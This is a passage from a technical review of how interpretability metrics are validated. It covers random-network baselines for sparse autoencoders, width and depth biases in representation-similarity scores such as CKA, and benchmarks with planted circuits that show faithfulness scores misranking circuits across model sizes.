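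Entropy alone would be a poor score, since the model with noise inputs has high entropy but latents that nobody can describe. Entropy is more informative when combined with description quality. In the random models, latents spread over many tokens tended to have worse descriptions, and only the trained model had latents that were both spread over many tokens and well described. Heap and colleagues call the measure preliminary and do not treat it as a direct measure of abstractness. They stress that SAEs may capture much more in trained models than in random ones, and conclude only that a high average score does not show this.

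Whether a random network is a proper zero point depends on what the metric is meant to measure. A latent that is active only on "tasks" is easy to describe, even in a random network, so the judge's high score is accurate if the metric is meant to measure how easily people can describe latents. But a random network has learned nothing, so its scores are the floor if the metric is meant to measure how well latents reveal what a model has learned.

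### Randomizing the autoencoder

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) gives further evidence that high scores are possible without learned structure. It trained SAEs on a trained and a randomly initialized GPT-2 and found that descriptions of their latents could score highly for both. On the random model, however, SAEs trained from different random starting points did not find the same latents, so the paper proposes reproducibility as an additional check.

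Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and instead restricted what the SAE could learn. An SAE has an encoder, which decides when each latent is active, and a decoder, which holds the direction each latent adds to the reconstruction. The researchers trained some SAEs with the encoder fixed at random values, some with the decoder fixed at random values, and some with a "soft-frozen" decoder, whose directions could move only a limited distance from their random starting points. They ran the main tests on Gemma-2-2B and further tests on Llama-3-8B.

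| Score | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained (L0 of 160) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Finding a concept with one latent (L0 of 225) | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing one fact without changing others (L0 of 160 or more) | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The first row is for one type of SAE and the other two are for a different type. When a language model wrote and judged the descriptions, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the fully trained one scored 0.90.

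Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, but some baselines come closer than others. The SAE with a soft-frozen decoder comes closest, and it is far from random. Its encoder was free to learn, and each decoder direction could turn by up to 37 degrees from its starting point (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). The SAEs with a fully frozen part did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing. The result is strongest for finding concepts, where a decoder with fixed random directions did as well as a trained one.

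That result also suggests another reason the floor could depend on model size. To find a concept, the test selects the latent that best separates positive from negative examples. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance. Dictionaries are usually larger for wider models, so larger models have more opportunities for chance matches. Their study compares two models from different families, so it cannot measure the size of this effect.

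They also tested SAEs on artificial data built from 3,200 known directions. In the more realistic of two settings, three of the four SAE types explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, mostly those that were active most often. They present their findings as a criticism of current scores, not of SAEs in general.

### Similarity scores and the width of a model

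Random baselines have also changed the evidence on whether different models come to represent the world the same way. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that neural networks' representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality as the networks grow. They found, for instance, that the better a language model was, the more similar its activations on captions were to vision models' activations on the matching images.

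Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that the scores behind this claim rise with a model's width and depth even if the models have nothing in common. One such score is centered kernel alignment (CKA). Researchers run the same n inputs through two models and put the activations in two tables, X and Y, with a row for each input and a column for each of the model's d dimensions. After subtracting each column's average, they calculate

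CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if the pairwise relations between inputs are the same in both models, apart from overall scale. One might expect it to be about 0 for unrelated models.

Suppose every number in X and Y is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution, and both models have width d.

1. XᵀY has d² entries. Each is a sum of n products of unrelated numbers. These sums average zero, but their squares average about n, so ‖XᵀY‖² is about nd².
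2. XᵀX has d entries on its diagonal, each about n, whose squares add up to dn². The other entries, roughly d² of them, behave like those in XᵀY and add about nd². The total is nd(n + d).
3. YᵀY has the same total, so the denominator of CKA is also about nd(n + d).

Dividing gives d / (n + d). If r is the ratio of width to number of inputs, d/n, the floor is

r / (1 + r)

With as many dimensions as inputs, two unrelated models have a CKA of about 0.5. With four times as many, it is about 0.8.

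The problem also occurs when the models have some real similarity. Gröger and colleagues prove that, with a fixed number of inputs, CKA approaches 1 as the width grows, even if the true similarity is low. In their example, the two models share part of the signal in each dimension. The same steps as above then give a measured CKA of about (c + r) / (1 + r), where c is the CKA with unlimited inputs.

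| Width / inputs (r) | CKA if nothing is shared | CKA if the true value is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

As width increases, the floor rises and the difference between the two columns shrinks from 0.27 to 0.03. In the factor model, a wider model has a higher intercept and a smaller loading. The simplest remedy is to use many more inputs than dimensions, although this becomes harder as models get wider.

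### Neighbour overlap and the search over layers

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap avoids most of the width problem. For each input, researchers find the k inputs with the most similar activations in each model, then calculate the share of these neighbours that the two models have in common. If the models are unrelated, each neighbour in one model has a k/(n − 1) chance of also being a neighbour in the other, where n is the number of inputs. The expected overlap, or floor, is therefore k/(n − 1), which does not depend on width. With 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs, it is about 0.01.

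Depth affects both scores. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two models correspond, so researchers often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models give 144 comparisons, while a 32-layer and a 40-layer model give 1,280. If the scores were independent and normally distributed around the floor, the highest would be about 2.6 standard deviations above it in the first case and 3.3 in the second. Neighbouring layers resemble one another, so the real effect should be smaller, but the extra comparisons between deeper models still make a high score more likely. Gröger and colleagues confirmed this with artificial models made of random numbers, whose highest CKA was greater with 128 layers than with two. Deeper models also tend to be wider, so the effects of depth and width usually combine.

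### Correcting the floor by shuffling

The formula r / (1 + r) assumes that variance is spread evenly over all dimensions, which is rarely true of real activations. Gröger and colleagues therefore estimate the floor from the data:

1. Calculate the similarity score for the real data.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y so that, for example, each image is paired with the wrong caption, and calculate the score again. Repeat this a few hundred times.
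3. Find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the scores exceed. (This τ is close to the floor but slightly above it.)
4. Calculate the corrected score, (score − τ) / (1 − τ), and replace negative values with 0.

If the reported score is the highest over all pairs of layers, each shuffle must apply to every layer at once, and the highest score must be recomputed after each shuffle. Correcting each pair separately and then taking the maximum still favours deep models.

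The correction can change which of two comparisons has the higher score. A raw CKA of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.20 becomes 0.50, while a raw CKA of 0.86 with a threshold of 0.80 becomes 0.30. Gröger and colleagues compared pairs of vision models from the same family on 1,024 images to check that the correction responds to width in real networks. The threshold rose with the combined width of the two models, with a correlation of 0.88.

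They then repeated the analysis of Huh and colleagues on 1,024 image-text pairs, with 204 combinations of a vision model and a language model. The models' widths ranged from 0.19 to 8 times the number of inputs. For each score, they correlated the language model's capability with its similarity to the vision model.

| Similarity score | Correlation before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
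| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with an unbiased estimator | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Neighbour overlap, 10 neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, 100 neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The unbiased estimator already removes most of the effect of width, so the fall from 0.65 to −0.01 probably comes mainly from correcting for the search over layers. The trend in linear CKA is much weaker after the correction but remains. Its correlation with capability is 0.45, so capability accounts for about 20% of its variance, down from 74%.

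All 204 combinations were still more similar than chance at the 5% level, on both CKA and neighbour overlap. The correction therefore weakens the evidence that overall structure becomes more similar as capability increases, but not the evidence that it is similar at all. Gröger and colleagues also tried a version of CKA that is sensitive to the exact distances between close neighbours, and found no significant similarity for most combinations. They conclude that models are converging on which inputs are close to one another, but not on how close they are. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and regard it as a weaker form of the Platonic one, since models with the same overall structure would also have the same neighbours.

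### When activations crowd into a few directions

A similarity score can also depend on how a model spreads its variance. Activations in language models are often anisotropic, meaning they point in similar directions and vary mostly along a few directions. This lowers the random floor of CKA. In the derivation above, d can be replaced by an effective width, which is the square of the total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances along each principal component. A model that is 4,096 wide but has nearly all its variance in two directions has an effective width of about 2 at most, so with 1,000 inputs its floor is close to 0. However, CKA then depends almost entirely on those two directions, even after correcting for the floor.

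Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, examined how far such scores can be trusted across model families. They measured how much 21 models from five families, with 125 million to 14 billion parameters, share representations between ten languages. Their scores included CKA, the mixture score and interlingual local overlap (ILO). The mixture score keeps the directions that hold 98% of the variance, fits a statistical cluster to each language, and counts how many tokens fit another language's cluster better than their own. ILO measures how often a token's five nearest neighbours include other languages. They compared these scores with transfer, which is how well a model performs a task in other languages after training on it in English.

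| Model | Directions holding 98% of variance | Mixture score | CKA | ILO | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 3,477 | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| BLOOM-560M | 20 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 1,702 | 0.03 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 2 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

The mixture score is the same for OPT, which was trained mostly on English, and XGLM, which was trained on 30 languages. In every model with a high mixture score, 98% of the variance at the highest-scoring layer lay in two directions. Classifiers could not identify the language from these two directions, but identified it with 96% to 99% accuracy from all the directions the score discards. A high mixture score therefore results from discarding the directions that carry language information, and does not show that the model treats the languages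 alike.

CKA stayed between 0.58 and 0.73 for all 21 models, and its rank correlation with transfer was 0.14. BLOOM-560M scored higher than Qwen3-8B, although Qwen transfers far better. Holmström and colleagues attribute the narrow range to a direction that all activations share. But standard CKA first subtracts the average activation, which removes a constant offset, so the few directions with the most variance are a more likely cause.

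ILO correlated with transfer at 0.90, and at 0.84 after controlling for parameter count. It was also the only score whose correlation with transfer held up (p = 0.014) when Holmström and colleagues tested it by shuffling transfer results only among models of the same family, so that differences between families could not produce the correlation. They caution that transfer depends on more than shared representations, and that ILO may correlate with it partly because both depend on how languages mix locally. They recommend reporting two diagnostics with any such score: the number of directions needed to hold 98% of the variance, and the average cosine similarity between random pairs of activations.

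### A corrected floor and an unknown slope

Correcting for the floor gives a score the same starting point across models, but it does not guarantee the same slope. CKA in the artificial example is an unusually favourable case, because subtracting the floor r / (1 + r) from (c + r) / (1 + r) and dividing by 1 minus the floor gives exactly c. The correction works here because the score is linear in c and always reaches 1 for perfect similarity, so the floor and the ceiling together determine the slope.

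For most interpretability metrics, the highest achievable score is unknown. Suppose that random latents score 0.60 in both a small and a large model when a judge tests their descriptions. Suppose also that an SAE that perfectly captured what the model had learned would score 0.95 in the small model but only 0.85 in the large one, because the large model's concepts are harder to put into words. An SAE halfway between random and perfect would then score 0.175 above random latents in the small model but only 0.125 above them in the large one, so the large model's SAE would look worse even though the random scores are equal.

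The same limit applies to the trend in neighbour overlap. The trend survived the correction because its floor was only about 0.01, so a rising floor can't explain it, but a rising slope still might. If half of the true neighbourhood structure is shared in two comparisons, but the score's slope is 0.3 in one and 0.4 in the other, the overlap will be 0.16 and 0.21. The slope could rise if more capable models separate near and distant inputs more clearly, so that small disturbances change fewer neighbours. Gröger and colleagues acknowledge that similarity between representations has no ground-truth scale. To estimate a slope, researchers need at least one case above the floor where they know the level of the construct independently of the score.

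## Tests on models whose mechanism is known

Random networks provide a baseline score for explanations when there is nothing to find. Researchers also build models around a mechanism they chose in advance, so they know which circuit is correct and can check whether better circuits get higher scores.

### Building a circuit into a model

*Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns a human-readable program into transformer weights. The circuit is known because the compiler assigns each step to a component. But Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that compiled models, unlike trained ones, have mostly zero weights and activations, so a method tuned on them may not suit a trained network.

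InterpBench instead contains small transformers trained to follow a given program. The researchers assign each step of the program to a component, such as an attention head, and train the transformer on three goals at once:

1. It should give the right output on ordinary inputs.
2. If the value of a program step and the activation of its assigned component are both replaced with their values on another input, the program and the transformer should give the same output.
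3. If the activation of an unassigned component is replaced in this way, the output should stay the same.

An earlier training method lacked the third goal. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2, and the transformer adds up three components that output 3x + 2, x and −x. Only the first is assigned to the program, but the other two cancel, so the transformer meets the first two goals. If x is 1 and the second component is set to its value for x = 4, however, the output becomes 8 instead of 5. The third goal penalises this dependence on components that aren't assigned to the program.

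InterpBench has 86 models, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified version of GPT-2 Small's name-completion circuit. Gupta and colleagues trained each of the 16 main models until it met the second and third goals on every validation example.

Even in these models, the true circuit is exact only for some kinds of ablation. Zeroing a component can remove a constant that the output depends on, as in the tiny transformer that Miller and colleagues analysed. Gupta and colleagues found that some components outside the circuit had an effect when set to zero but not when replaced with averages.

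### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* tested faithfulness scores on two suites. One contains ten InterpBench models. The other contains four tasks with previously published circuits in ordinarily trained models, three in GPT-2 Small and one in a four-layer transformer.

The study compared pairs of circuits of the same size in the same model. For each circuit, it measured agreement, the share of answers on 100 unseen prompts that matched the full model's. For a task about years, it counted valid answers instead. It measured faithfulness on another 100 prompts. A pair is misranked if one circuit has higher agreement but the other has higher faithfulness. Ties do not count as misranked.

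The study used three faithfulness scores. The first is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the circuit's output probabilities are from the full model's. The other two are the gaps between right and wrong answers in logits and in probabilities. The study computed each score under three kinds of ablation: replacing activations with ones from other prompts (resampling), with averages, and with zeros.

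Some circuits came from controlled edits that replaced from one component to 75% of those in the known or published circuit. Others came from 1,680 runs of four automated search methods. The table gives the percentage of misranked pairs among those in which neither circuit is the original.

| Circuits compared | Faithfulness score | Resampling | Average | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited, both suites | KL divergence | 3.7 | 8.3 | 33.0 |
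| | Logit difference | 6.1 | 7.8 | 18.6 |
| | Probability difference | 5.2 | 7.8 | 24.9 |
| Search results, pretrained models | KL divergence | 18.0 | 27.6 | 41.2 |
| | Logit difference | 16.4 | 27.0 | 38.2 |
| | Probability difference | 17.6 | 30.4 | 39.9 |
| Search results, InterpBench | KL divergence | 8.7 | 12.0 | 28.9 |
| | Logit difference | 21.7 | 23.0 | 27.0 |
| | Probability difference | 7.4 | 10.5 | 26.9 |

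Many of these errors are small. Among search results in pretrained models, KL divergence under resampling misranked 959 pairs, but the two circuits differed by at least five percentage points in only 36 of them. Zero ablation produced larger errors. On edited circuits for the task about years, it misranked 53% of pairs, with an average loss of 26 points. On two InterpBench tasks, it misranked 70% of pairs. Choosing at random would misrank no more than half, so in these cases higher faithfulness tended to go with worse circuits.

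The measure of agreement affects these rates because it always uses resampling, which gives faithfulness scores under resampling an advantage over the other two. The probabilities and the answers can also disagree without either being wrong, because a small change in probability can flip the answer when two options are nearly tied. According to the study, agreement concerns behaviour, and a circuit can match the model's answers without being the real mechanism. On one InterpBench task, circuits found by a search method agreed with the model on 100% of answers, while the planted circuit agreed on 97.8%.

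The study attributes many of the errors to what it calls context distortion. Ablating everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the components inside it, and this affects some circuits more than others. To test this explanation, the study took 100 pairs misranked on both sets of prompts and restored the full model's own activations on some connections outside the circuits. In 96 pairs, including 49 of the 50 originally scored under resampling, at least one such restoration gave the better circuit the higher score on both sets. However, the search covered up to 50 restorations per pair and had no matched random controls, so it is unclear how often it would also have reversed a correct ranking.

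### Why misranking is worse than a shifted zero point

Correcting a score's starting point or slope keeps the circuits within each model in the same order, so it cannot repair a misranking.

A misranking can distort a comparison between models. Suppose a search finds two circuits in each of two models, one with 95% agreement and one with 80%. Their faithfulness scores are 0.85 and 0.75 in the small model, and 0.80 and 0.90 in the large model. A researcher who reports the most faithful circuit from each model will report scores of 0.85 and 0.90 and conclude that the large model has the better explanation, even though the circuit chosen from the large model has 80% agreement and the one from the small model has 95%.

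The risk grows when the score also guides the search. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, trained a search program on a reward based on KL divergence, so a misranking could lead it to choose worse circuits. Khadka checked the results against published circuits, and the program found 7 of 7 known components for one new behaviour and 11 of 12 for another. But this check works only for behaviours that people have already analysed, and all the tests used GPT-2 Small.

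### Planted circuits and pretrained models

For search results scored by KL divergence under resampling, misranking was about twice as common in the pretrained suite as in InterpBench. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* does not attribute the difference to model size or to InterpBench's artificial construction, because the suites also differ in their tasks, circuits and how often pairs tie.

About 38% of the InterpBench pairs tied on agreement, compared with 15% of the pairs from pretrained models. A tied pair cannot be misranked, so the last two columns below, calculated from the study's counts, leave ties out.

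| Ablation | Pretrained, all pairs | InterpBench, all pairs | Pretrained, no ties | InterpBench, no ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 18.0% | 8.7% | 21.3% | 14.0% |
| Average | 27.6% | 12.0% | 32.6% | 19.3% |
| Zero | 41.2% | 28.9% | 48.8% | 46.5% |

Ties explain part of the difference under resampling and most of it under zero ablation. The choice of score also matters, because InterpBench has the higher rate with the logit difference under resampling, even when ties are included. Misranking therefore occurs in both kinds of model, but these results don't measure how it changes with size.

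### Do search methods keep their rank order?

Researchers can also compare methods for finding circuits. A method that is good at finding a planted circuit should also do well on real language models. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), tested such methods on a planted name-completion circuit and on the same task in four language models.

For the planted circuit, they measured mechanism recovery with AUROC, here the probability that a method ranks a true connection above a false one. Nobody knows the true circuit in the language models, so there they used circuit-model distance. This takes faithfulness f at many circuit sizes, from almost no connections to all of them, and averages its distance from the ideal value of 1:

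distance = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

Here k is the share of connections kept, from 0 to 1, and a distance of 0 is best. Most methods in the table use gradients to estimate how important connections or individual neurons are. Integrated gradients improve the estimate by averaging over several intermediate points. "Swapped" means the method uses activations from another input, and "average" means it uses average activations.

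| Method | Planted circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 Small | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| Connections, average | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Connections, swapped | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Connections, integrated over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
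| Connections, integrated over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Neurons, swapped | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Neurons, integrated | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

Seven methods other than random choice have results for all five models. Their rank order is nearly the same in the four language models, with pairwise rank correlations of 0.93 to 1.00. The correlations between the planted-circuit model and the language models are lower, from 0.47 to 0.67. These figures, calculated from the table, are rough because there are only seven methods and rounding creates several ties.

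The stable order across language models is encouraging because the models come from four families and the largest has more than 60 times as many parameters as the smallest. But all four columns use the same score, so they may share its biases. The table shows one. Searching with average activations recovered the planted circuit slightly better than searching with swapped activations (0.78 against 0.73), but its distance in GPT-2 Small was almost ten times as large. Mueller and colleagues expected circuits found with swapped activations to do better on distance because the test also uses them.

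Other methods changed rank more. Information flow routes, which look for components with similar outputs and inputs, matched one of the integrated-gradient methods on the planted circuit but did worse than random choice in Gemma and Llama. Exact patching had the lowest distance in GPT-2 Small, but did poorly in Qwen and worse than random choice on the planted circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest this could be because they ran it on fewer examples to save time. Exact patching also tests one connection at a time, which may not predict the effect of removing many together.

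A lower distance in a larger model does not show that its circuit is easier to find. With the method that uses average activations, the distance fell from 0.29 in GPT-2 Small to 0.04 in Llama, while the random-choice baseline stayed at about 0.75. The method may have found more of the mechanism in Llama, or an equally incomplete result may have scored better there. Telling these explanations apart would require a known circuit in a model like Llama.

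Random choice scored 0.44 on the planted model instead of the expected 0.5, so differences of a few hundredths may be noise. The result also comes from only one planted model, and planted models may suit some methods better than others. Gupta and colleagues found that the basic gradient method for connections did poorly on their 16 main models, while a version with integrated gradients did about as well as a slower method that tests each connection by ablation. They noticed that the gradients in their models were very small, possibly because the models had been trained until they met the training goals perfectly. But in MIB's planted model, the basic method did slightly better than one of the two integrated versions.

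Newer methods have improved distance, but it is unclear whether they find more of the true mechanism. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition on the same benchmark. One entry, which dropped connections whose effects changed sign between samples, had distances between 0.01 and 0.04 on the name-completion task in all four language models. Another, which scored whole paths through the network, had a distance of 0.02 in GPT-2 Small and 0.57 in Qwen2.5. The report gives no planted-circuit results for the new entries.

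### Planting one circuit at several sizes

Models whose mechanism is known are mostly very small. MIB's planted model has six layers, four attention heads per layer and a width of 64, one-twelfth of GPT-2 Small's. Each InterpBench model performs a single task, whereas a language model performs many with the same components. According to *Tracr*, researchers will probably never compile a full language model. Newer work still relies on these small models. For example, *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses InterpBench to test AI agents.

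Gupta and colleagues argue that InterpBench is still useful as a worst-case test, because a method that fails on such simple models will not work on the most advanced ones. The small gradients weaken this argument, since a method could fail because of how the models were trained. Success on InterpBench is also weak evidence that a method will work on large models, which have many more components that could mislead a search.

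A more informative experiment would plant the same circuit in models of several sizes. Researchers could train transformers with widths of 64, 256 and 1,024 to follow one program while also learning to predict ordinary text, and repeat each size from several random starting points. They could then score circuits that contain known shares of the planted mechanism. With invented figures, the results might be:

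| Share of planted circuit included | Score in small model | Score in large model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.90 |

A score of 0.60 would then correspond to 50% of the mechanism in the large model but about 63% in the small one. Because the researchers set the true level, they could estimate the intercept and slope at each size, which they could not do by damaging an unknown circuit. They could also measure whether misranking becomes more common as models grow.

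Tests should use the same program at every model size, because replacing the same share of connections can have very different effects on different programs. When *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* replaced 75% of the connections in InterpBench circuits, average agreement fell to 3% on one task but only to 90% on another. Some connections also matter more than others, so researchers should remove the same program steps from each model, not just the same percentage of connections.

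The results would apply most directly to planted circuits. Strict training confines a computation to its assigned components, whereas a large language model may spread it over many components or have backups. Researchers could also vary this spread by assigning a step to one head in some models and several in others. If the score's intercept or slope changed with the number of heads, they would also need to know how real models of different sizes arrange the same computation.

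## Circuits compared across model sizes and architectures

Researchers need to find the same mechanism in a large model and a small one before they can say it is harder to isolate in the large one. This requirement is configural invariance applied to circuits. Training the same program into several models would guarantee this. In ordinary language models, researchers have to search each model separately and then decide whether the mechanisms they found are the same.

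### What "the same mechanism" can mean

Attention heads have no natural order within a layer, so there is no reason to expect the third head of layer 4 to do the same job in two models, even if they share an architecture and training data. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) proposes five kinds of correspondence that researchers could look for instead.

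| Kind | What matches between the models |
|---|---|
| Functional | Components do the same job, wherever they are |
| Developmental | Components appear at a similar point in training |
| Positional | Components sit in the same layer or at the same relative depth |
| Relational | Components interact with other components in the same way |
| Configurational | Components occupy a particular region of weight or activation space |

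Trott treats functional correspondence as the minimum standard and the other kinds as additional evidence. (Configurational correspondence is about geometry and has nothing to do with configural invariance.)

Trott then tested developmental and positional correspondence on 1-back heads, which direct attention from each token to the one just before it. A head's score on a sentence of n tokens is its average attention to the previous token:

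R = [A(2, 1) + A(3, 2) + … + A(n, n − 1)] / (n − 1)

Trott measured how much attention tokens give to one another at 16 points in training for Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, using nine training runs of each size. At every size, strong 1-back heads, which attend mainly to the previous token, emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. The layer in which they formed was less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter model, they tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and in layer 4 in others.

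Larger models developed 1-back attention slightly earlier and reached higher peaks. This is a problem for methods that identify a type of head by a fixed cut-off. If, hypothetically, the best 1-back head scored 0.6 in a small model and 0.8 in a large one, a cut-off of 0.7 would find the head type only in the large model, even if both heads did the same job. Trott measured only where the heads attend, not whether they affect the model's predictions.

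### Similar attention, different roles

Attention patterns can be a poor guide to function. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) compared Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which each use about a billion parameters per token, on four tasks. One was name completion, where the model has to pick the name that has appeared only once.

Earlier research on GPT-2 Small had explained this behaviour with several types of head, including previous-token heads (also called 1-back heads). S-Inhibition heads suppress the repeated name, and name-mover heads attend to the other name and copy it. Xu selected heads of each type by their attention patterns, replaced their outputs with averages, and measured the change in accuracy.

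| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90% | 88% | 59% |
| Previous-token | −82 points | +6 | +26 |
| Name-mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-Inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

No type of head was necessary in all three models, and removing some types improved performance. No two of the 12 combinations of the four tasks and three models had both the same most important head type and a similar effect size. Removing random heads from the layers that contain OLMo's name-mover heads also lowered performance by about 10 points, so not every figure in the table reflects the specific role of a head type. Xu had only one training run per model, so some of the differences could be due to chance in training.

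The choice of metric also affects whether a head type seems to matter. Removing the S-Inhibition heads from OLMoE hardly changed its accuracy, but it reduced the average logit gap between the right and wrong names from 3.95 to 0.95.

Researchers can still compare the faithfulness of the best circuits found in Pythia and OLMo, even if the models use different mechanisms. But a larger circuit in one model does not show that a single mechanism has grown or spread out.

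### Interpretive equivalence

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a test of whether two models share a mechanism that doesn't require describing the mechanism first. It defines an interpretation as a human-understandable algorithm that matches what a model does on a task, and an implementation as any model that the algorithm describes. Two interpretations are equivalent if every implementation of one is also an implementation of the other.

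In practice the match will only be approximate, so the paper defines a distance D between two interpretations. D is the largest distance from any implementation of one interpretation to the closest implementation of the other, taken in both directions. The interpretations are approximately equivalent if D is below a chosen limit.

Nobody can list every implementation, but Sun and Toneva prove that D is tied to something researchers can measure. Let R be the error when a linear map predicts each model's activations from the other's. In simplified notation, their two main bounds are

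(R − a) / (1 + L) ≤ D ≤ R + a + 2ω + κ₁ + κ₂

Here, *a* covers differences between the models' outputs and the error in relating those outputs to activations. *L* is how sharply activations can change when the circuit changes slightly, and ω (omega) is the error in judging distances between circuits from activations. Each κ (kappa) is how much implementations of the same interpretation can differ.

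If two models' activations are very different, the lower bound implies that their interpretations differ too. Similar activations imply similar interpretations only if κ₁ and κ₂ are small. A vague interpretation such as "the model reads the sentence and outputs the right name" fits many different networks, so κ is large and the upper bound is loose.

Their practical test, called Congruity, works as follows:

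1. Make a modified copy of each model by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave the interpretation the same.
2. Check whether the first model's activations are closer to those of its own copy than to those of the second model. Do the same for the second model.
3. Repeat this n times and let c be the number of checks in which a model was closer to its own copy. Congruity is 1 − |c/n − 1|.

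If the two models are indistinguishable, each check is like a coin toss, so c/n is about 1 and Congruity is about 1. If each model is always closer to its own copy, c/n is 2 and Congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tested congruity on 600 small transformers, each built to use one of six known algorithms for checking whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the four algorithms that sort the numbers, but 0.01 between those and the two that count them. On name completion, it averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two families. This agrees with earlier manual analyses, which found that GPT-2 models share one circuit and Pythia models share a different one.

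The test on known algorithms is the stronger evidence, because models in one family share a tokenizer and training data, which could make their activations similar even if their mechanisms differed. The procedure also starts from a known circuit for each model, so a mistake in either circuit would affect the result.

### The case for consistency across sizes

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) did the manual analysis of Pythia in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They searched for circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points in training, on four tasks: completing a name, choosing a pronoun of the right gender, giving a year later than a stated one, and making a verb agree with its subject. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the full model's performance.

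The types of head and the order in which they work were largely the same across model sizes. In every model from 160 million parameters up, name completion relied on S-Inhibition heads feeding name-mover heads, along with copy suppression heads, which lower the probability of a repeated name. Name-mover and copy suppression heads accounted for more than 70% of the effect that Tigges and colleagues measured at the last step. These heads emerged after similar amounts of training at each size.

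Individual heads were less stable. One head in Pythia-160M was a name-mover from about 4 billion to about 30 billion tokens of training, then stopped. Another head took over late in training from the model's main successor head, which continues sequences such as days of the week. In Trott's terms, the circuits corresponded in function, development and the relations between components, but not in exact position.

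Pythia-160M did not use duplicate-token heads, which detect repeated names, but the larger models did. Copy suppression heads improved performance in Pythia but lowered it in the original GPT-2 Small circuit. A researcher who matched these heads by type and compared their contributions would be comparing effects with opposite signs.

Circuits also tended to contain more components in larger models, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 between model size and circuit size. But Pythia has only six model sizes in that range, so a correlation must reach about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and only the task about years has one that high.

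Tigges and colleagues caution that they studied one model family and only tasks simple enough for small models. They examined the algorithm in detail only for name completion. Their results therefore support comparing scores for that behaviour within Pythia, but harder tasks may have several solutions, and models of different sizes may learn different ones.

### Why overlap between circuits can mislead

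Many studies compare circuits by counting shared components, and small details of the count can change the result. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers with about 416 million parameters to predict the next step of short logical proofs. They compared an ordinary version with one in which training forced 75% of the weights to zero, and listed the ten heads with the most connections in each version's circuit. The Jaccard index of the two lists averaged 0.666, which suggests a largely shared circuit.

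However, many heads had equal scores, and the procedure broke ties by head number, which favours the same numbers in both lists. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the index fell to 0.028. A comparison based on groups of connections gave 0.163, close to the 0.155 expected by chance. A separate analysis with no ties also found almost no overlap between the most important heads.

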